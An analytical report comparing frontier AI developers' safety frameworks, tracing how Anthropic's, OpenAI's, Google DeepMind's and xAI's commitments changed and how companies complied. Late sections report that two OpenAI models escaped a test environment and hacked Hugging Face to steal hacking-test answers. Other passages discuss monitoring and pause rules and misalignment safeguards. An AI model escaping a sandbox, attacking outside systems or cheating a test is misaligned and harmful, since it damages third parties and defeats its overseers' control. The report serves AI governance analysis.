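Four of the leading developers measure risk against their rivals' models or let rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. The wording differs in ways that matter for checking:

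| Company | What its framework allowed when SaferAI scored it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability, subject to several conditions |
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival with a similarly dangerous model lacks equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose |
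| Meta | A model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI made an announcement, but they would have more trouble checking the comparison, which depends on how both companies' safeguards work. OpenAI alone decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act.

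The argument for these clauses is that a careful company achieves little by holding back if a careless one has already released something equally dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that fixed thresholds can put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But small increases in risk add up across companies. Suppose a model without safeguards creates a 2% yearly chance of a major attack. If five other developers each drop their safeguards because doing so would add only 0.2 percentage points, the chance rises to 3%, even though each judged its own contribution correctly.

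SaferAI's 34% score applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic released a substantially changed version on 24 February 2026. That version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It could score higher than version 2.2 on some criteria and lower on others.

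### Can a document demand anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines one framework much more closely. It uses affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what objects allow people to do. In the theory's terms, a road sign "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" to let them through.

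The researchers sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly they push someone to act. "Allow" is neutral, "encourage" and "request" are stronger, and "demand" means that nobody can work around the provision. Provisions that hinder an action "discourage" it, and those that block it "refuse" it. The researchers classified many provisions as requests and none as demands.

The framework requests systematic testing in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The chief executive (or someone he designates) appoints the group, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A board committee can review his decisions and the board can reverse them, but the researchers also classed this oversight as a request.

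Part of this result comes from the method. Coggins and colleagues support their finding partly by observing that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no written policy could be classed as a demand, and a framework that gave an independent inspector a veto would score no better than OpenAI's. They also applied the reasoning inconsistently, because they classed the sentence that stops the advisory group from blocking the chief executive as a refusal, which is supposed to be as strong as a demand, even though that sentence is in the same PDF.

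The paper's other reason is much better because it depends on what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive bypass the risk evaluations, and another company could have written one that did not. This finding would hold even if the paper had never used the word "demand".

Two other conclusions by Coggins and colleagues are weaker. They say that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with a Medium level of dangerous capability, because it removed the "low" and "medium" labels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. By the researchers' own definitions, this looks more like allowing a release than encouraging one. They also criticise OpenAI for prioritising only three of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. The other 21 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophic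 risks might reasonably leave to other documents. They acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework.

The two assessments differ most sharply on the board. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight because OpenAI says in writing that the board can reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would use this power, since its attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 failed. They add that he helps lead the safety committee, but they cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which doesn't establish who led it a year later.

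### Grades from an expert panel

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is their safety frameworks, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. Seven experts graded the companies using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged their grades.

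Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B-. The reviewers found it the most detailed and praised its definitions, thresholds and outside reviews. They complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its advisers. They could not tell who has the authority to make decisions at Google DeepMind. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

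Yet Anthropic's grade had risen from the C+ it received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published before the company weakened its promise. The experts may have thought that the new policy's detail outweighed this change. The panel had also gained a member, and not every expert graded every area, so part of the rise may come from who graded. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether either explanation is right.

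The grades reflect more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, each got a D- even though neither had published a framework, because they received some credit for signing safety commitments or having dedicated safety teams.

### Asking for probabilities

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They objected that no company had set out a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe or given a figure for the risk it would accept once its safeguards were in place. The essay appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose contributors speak only for themselves.

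The criteria include whether developers ask how likely their tests are to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has such an ability, and that its tests would detect it four times out of five. The chance that the model has the ability and passes anyway is then 2%. Companies currently disclose neither estimate, so critics have no figures to dispute.

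The essay also shows that confident wording can hide uncertainty. It adds "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that one set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", and it changes Google DeepMind's reference to models "reaching" a capability level to "assessed as reaching" it. A model may have an ability that testing did not reveal. These hedges make the statements more accurate, and they are not discretionary language, because a company that says "we believe" still has to do what it promised.

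Collman and colleagues found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy as well. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that the threats it was not evaluating posed no substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They point out that this lack of understanding is not evidence that the risk is small.

Developers could reply that any probability they gave would be a guess. The critics accept this but think publishing the guess would let others examine its reasoning, and they note that NASA publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure. SaferAI's results partly support the developers, since risk analysis was the area where even the best provisions scored poorly. A guess published with its reasoning would still be easier to check than a claim that risk is "acceptable", provided the company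 did not present the guess as a measurement.

The critics also think the companies avoid numbers because honest estimates would alarm investors and governments. This is plausible, but the critics admit they can only guess at the mix of motives. Their comments on OpenAI concern its December 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025.

### How the assessors rank the same companies

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both assessed the frameworks of the five leading developers. The table gives the institute's grades for frameworks, not its overall grades.

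| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top and xAI at or near the bottom. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's categories for judging frameworks and used evidence SaferAI had collected, although the experts set their own grades.

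Assessors disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher because Meta explained in more detail how a catastrophe might happen, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. SaferAI thinks other assessors prefer Google DeepMind because they also count safety research and model documentation. That may explain the institute's overall grades, but it explains less about its grades for frameworks alone, where the experts used the same categories as SaferAI. The experts may have given discretionary language less weight. Collman and colleagues also considered Google DeepMind's framework one of the two stronger ones, but they read the February 2025 version, which was more specific than the one SaferAI scored.

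### Are nuclear power and aviation fair benchmarks?

The top score was only 34%, but SaferAI set a standard that it calls aspirational. Nuclear and aviation engineers have decades of accident records and a good understanding of how their machines fail. AI developers have neither, and some argue that rigid rules would be premature. However, they describe the possible harms in terms of thousands of deaths, and the industry's inexperience does not make those harms less severe.

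The comparison is fairest on criteria that a company can meet simply by making a decision. A company can name the person responsible for a risk, appoint an internal auditor or give a date for its next tests without any accident records, but it might need such records to calculate the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A low governance score is therefore stronger evidence of a poor framework than a low score for risk analysis.

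The benchmark also suits some companies better than others. Cohere, which came last and focuses less on catastrophic risks than most, left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions, although most other companies gave no explanation.

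## How safety commitments change between versions

AI developers revise their safety frameworks so often that a framework's score can be out of date within months. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Comparing successive versions of one company's policy is a good way to tell whether the wording is getting vaguer, because the company and the subject stay the same.

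A promise can also get weaker without getting vaguer. If a company changes its promise from testing every three months to testing every six, it has promised less, but readers can check the new promise as easily as the old one.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. xAI published one text in February 2025 and another in August. Some of the wording changed as follows:

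| | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: how much AI must speed up AI research to reach a threshold | "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates | Compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who makes decisions | Named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: revising the framework | "will be updated" | "may be updated" |
| xAI: what the company does about a risk | "would" | "may" |

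Suppose some measure of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024 and then by 20 points in a single year. Under the earlier text, a reader could say that progress had doubled. Under the later one, the answer depends on which past period the company chooses for comparison. If the measure rose by 5 points a year before 2020 and by 18 last year, the same 20 points could be a fourfold increase or hardly any increase. The "e.g." in the earlier text meant that doubling was only an illustration, but critics could still base an argument on it.

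The phrase "appropriate governance function" doesn't need updating however the company reorganises. But it doesn't name a specific body, so outsiders can't ask whether that body met or who sits on it, as they could with a named council.

Google DeepMind could defend dropping the "2x" the way Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds, but that defence is much weaker for changing "will" or "would" to "may". These are only a few phrases from long documents, so they are not enough to show that either framework became looser overall.

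### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described in some detail ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for the next generation. It left the higher levels largely undefined, but Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so the deadline depended on reaching ASL-3 rather than on a date.

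Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic would now use the best available evidence to argue that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, instead of specifying its tests in advance. It said the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new version also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had completed its latest tests three days late, a small lapse that nobody could have identified without an exact deadline.

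Anthropic removed the promise about ASL-4 in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

About seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that ASLs now referred to sets of safeguards. It later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold, and that the current policy did not include them.

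Anthropic withdrew the promise shortly before it would have had its first real effect, in May, so it did not break the policy then in force. It could also argue that it had not clearly "reached" ASL-3, since it applied those safeguards as a precaution without having established that the model needed them. And it needed only a description of the abilities that would require ASL-4, not a full definition of the level, to say that Opus 4 fell short of it. But without the warning tests, outsiders could not know in advance what result would have shown that a model was too close to ASL-4.

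Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. The change weakened the standard but was clearly stated.

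### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, sets out measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, but Anthropic says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

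Anthropic's new policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. For AI that can do the work of large teams of researchers, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Its own plans for that level include ambitious research projects on security, keeping complete records of AI development, and getting better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The plans are easier to check than the recommendations because they mostly describe activities, but a company could complete all of them and still have a model that a determined employee could misuse.

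Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports. The roadmap sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" but that it will grade itself on them. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that sets out the evidence on each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains why the benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that elects some of its directors) decide whether the cuts are that extensive.

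Some promises to delay remain, though they now depend on competitors and apply only to models that can automate AI research. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic promises to hold back such a model in two situations:

- It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
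- It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are close to building such a model, and Anthropic and one competitor are careful but the other is not. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead and one competitor would lack strong safeguards. This is probably the most likely situation in a competitive industry, and the one in which the two careful companies would most need to coordinate.

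### Revisions since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and most of the changes made it more definite. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer either to AI progress as a whole or to individual researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified that it meant the first.

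Under version 3.4, the threshold is reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. If computing power and better algorithms normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the same time.

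The text is also clearer about what does not count, so critics can now see what the rule is, even if they think it is wrong. For example, if progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the speed of research relative to what it would have been. Anthropic says it would not treat this as reaching the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before.

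The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, the model had to "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and the potential damage had to be "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current version requires more of the model, which must be able to substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. It also describes the team that would use the model, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

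Some changes affect who can check the company's work. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to acknowledge each redaction in a public report. In the same update, it reduced the audience for completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

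### OpenAI's framework and the posts around it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had a scorecard for rating the risk in each area it tracked. OpenAI would not release a model if its risk was still rated above "medium" after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that under version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The beta also allowed this if safeguards brought the rating down to "medium" or below. But it gave the remaining risk a published rating, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" that risk.

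OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, promised "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But the essay objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked.

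On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Version 2's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model can reach it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". "Many" and "hardened" have no clear boundary, but the wording was definite enough for OpenAI to act on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so.

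By then OpenAI had decided that the framework needed rewriting. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of it dated back to 2023, and models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "will evolve" the framework but gives no date.

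The same post has some of the most exact safety rules that any developer has published. OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". An auditor with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI follows these rules. "Aim to" and "expected to" leave OpenAI some discretion, but much less than "sufficiently minimized" does.

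OpenAI has continued to publish rules outside the Preparedness Framework. In May it issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union and includes a section on how the company makes changes. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify the practice was in progress.

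OpenAI's article *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. The article is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It includes some exact figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a new control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

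These posts make OpenAI's practices more specific but make changes harder to follow. If OpenAI lengthened the 30-minute limit to two hours, the text of the Preparedness Framework would stay the same. Readers would have to notice the new post and remember the old one, and they could not be sure whether the old one had been a commitment or a description of OpenAI's practice at the time.

### The argument over version 3.0

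Anthropic (2026) explained its rewrite by describing what had gone wrong with the old policy. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

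Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

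The most important argument Anthropic gives for the change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the rewrite, thinks that the specific early commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

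Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He does not think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. He thinks announcing the change was better than breaking the policy later, but that a company that drops a promise for good reasons should still face consequences for having made it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it.

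Both sides largely agree that the old promise could not last, but they disagree about what that implies. The critics' point about trust matters even to someone who cares only about consequences, because Anthropic's new policy also depends on trust. The policy's remaining promises to delay are partly meant to encourage other companies to invest in safety and to show that they have. A rival that expects Anthropic to revise a promise when it becomes hard to keep has less reason to respond.

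Anthropic's claim that the old policy ignored what competitors did is only partly right, because version 2.2 already had a competitor clause that let the company lower its safeguards. The policies differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to hold back unless it had reason to use that clause, whereas the new policy lets it go ahead unless it has strong evidence that one of the conditions for delay applies. Anthropic must still explain its reasons in a risk report, and if comparisons with other developers play a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Whether the new policy is safer depends on how often a pause by one company would let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen".

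Anthropic's own account also gives critics some support. It says the old requirements made it develop better filters for dangerous content, and that other developers soon adopted similar frameworks. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that even loosely binding commitments were useful. Anthropic hopes its public goals will put the same pressure on staff. They might, but missing a goal would cause the company some embarrassment rather than stop a launch, as missing a requirement was supposed to do.

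GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also values the roadmaps and risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### Is there a general drift towards vagueness?

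The table sorts 17 of these changes by whether they made the text easier to check and whether they required more of the company. Some classifications are debatable.

| | Asks less | Mixed or unclear | Asks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder to check** | Google DeepMind's "may be updated"; xAI's "may"; Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4; Anthropic's unilateral pause | Google DeepMind's "historical rates" and unnamed governance function; Anthropic's end to fixed tests; OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" | None |
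| **About the same** | Anthropic's longer testing interval, insider exclusions and smaller audience for unredacted reports | None | None |
| **Easier to check** | None | Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and novel weapons | Anthropic's risk reports, trust-ordered reviews and disclosure of redactions; OpenAI's monitoring rules |

Eight changes made the text harder to check and six made it easier, which is a small difference, but the two kinds mostly came at different times. Seven of the eight that made checking harder came in 2024 or 2025, and the eighth was the end of the unilateral pause in February 2026. All six that made it easier came in 2026. The 2026 changes come only from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are not evidence about the rest of the industry.

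The subject of the promises has changed too. The promises that companies have dropped include the firmest ones about when they would stop, and most of the new ones are about what they will measure and publish. The main exception is OpenAI's monitoring rules, which set out when staff should pause an activity. A reader of Anthropic's current policy can learn much more about its models than a reader of the 2023 version could, but has less basis for predicting what the company will do if the findings are bad.

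### Why a change log matters

Anthropic accounts for 11 of the 17 changes, partly because it keeps old versions online and lists what it altered. A company that replaced a file without saying so would look more consistent in this count, so the count is a poor measure of how reliable a company is.

A useful change log must also list what the company removed. Anthropic described version 2.1 in two places. In the policy document's change log, it says it has "decided not to maintain" the promise about the next level. In the summary on its web page, it calls the updates "minor" and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Someone who read only the web page would have thought that the policy had gained a commitment. It is a little unfair to say that Anthropic hid the change, since the change log disclosed it, but Obsolete could reasonably call it quiet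 because the web page left it out.

Version 3.0 is the biggest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, but its entry in the change log is one of the shortest. The entry describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. Anthropic's web page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0, so readers had to work out for themselves which earlier commitments remained.

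Dates in a log also let outsiders ask whether a company dropped a rule just as it was about to matter. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. A company might do this to escape an inconvenient rule, or because getting close to the threshold had shown that the rule did not work. Anthropic gives the second explanation, and says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. The log cannot show which explanation is right.

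## Safety commitments compared with what companies did

A change log shows what a company promised and when. Checking whether the company kept its promises requires comparing their wording with its conduct, which outsiders often cannot see. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They found public evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised.

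### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies had made eight commitments, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images. The researchers split the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence.

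The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met four (13%). On the commitment to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored 0% and the average was 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%.)

A score of 0 can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. A company that keeps its model weights in a guarded facility but never mentions it gets the same 0 as one that leaves them on an ordinary server. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published enough to score 1 on each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably have published more. The researchers add that the commitment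 was a poor fit for some signatories, which largely did not develop models.

A score of 1 means only that a company described doing something, because Wang and colleagues used the companies' own documents and left out leaks and press reports. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of the companies had no models that produced either, so they kept that promise without having to do anything.

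The vaguest commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy, protecting children and similar aims. Wang and colleagues doubted whether such broad commitments mean anything. They could not tell what would count as enough, so they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

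The vagueness also affected the scoring. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them. That figure overstates their consistency, because two people who each answered "yes" half the time at random would agree on 50%. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording, and all four discussed the disputed scores until they agreed. The study is therefore good evidence of how little companies had published about their promises, but much weaker evidence of how many they had broken.

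In late September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Whether the companies keep this commitment will be hard to judge, because "robust" has no clear boundary and outsiders cannot see internal controls.

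### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without that protection. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and possibly California's new AI safety law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

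In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on those safeguards would need to show. It argued that the framework's safeguard requirement did not apply, rather than claiming to have met it. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

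Those words do appear in the framework, but in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model that could get past the company's monitoring might weaken the company's control over every other risk. There is no mention of autonomy in the safeguards column. OpenAI can fairly argue that each safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it, and that the only misalignment risk listed there involves autonomy.

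Two features of the framework's text support the critics' view that the cybersecurity requirement doesn't depend on autonomy. Other items in the safeguards column state conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have added one about autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models with High capability in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry.

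Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Ten months before the dispute, the critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI may be right about what it intended.

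OpenAI needed grounds, even on its own reading, for thinking the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The same caution about autonomy might well have triggered the disputed safeguards. US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours, although it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one test by the security firm Irregular.

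So the case depended on the meaning of the phrase "in conjunction with", and then on an ability that OpenAI had defined but could not measure well. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any finding on the model since.

### What OpenAI did at its Critical threshold

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts thought these models had reached that threshold.

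One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, also pointed out where OpenAI could disagree. The threshold requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which might mean deeper control over a computer than the models gained. But a model can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The severity wording does not apply to that route, but critics would still have to show that the strategy was "novel" and the target "hardened". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and later said it had assessed Sol as High.

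The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence. Johnston argued that models able to hack another company for days without human help clearly had long-range autonomy. If they did, the safeguards against misalignment should have applied to them even on OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with".

OpenAI had a clearer test of its promise in August, when it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced that it was introducing stricter controls and pausing only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This partial pause may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company could meet that condition by writing the standard, although the framework separately requires adequate safeguards while development continues.

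The threshold still changed what OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer will act on a capability threshold even when its terms are unclear and acting on it is expensive.

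### Deep Think and "meaningful new capabilities"

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning about a question. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbolic puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as quoted by Gallagher, calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

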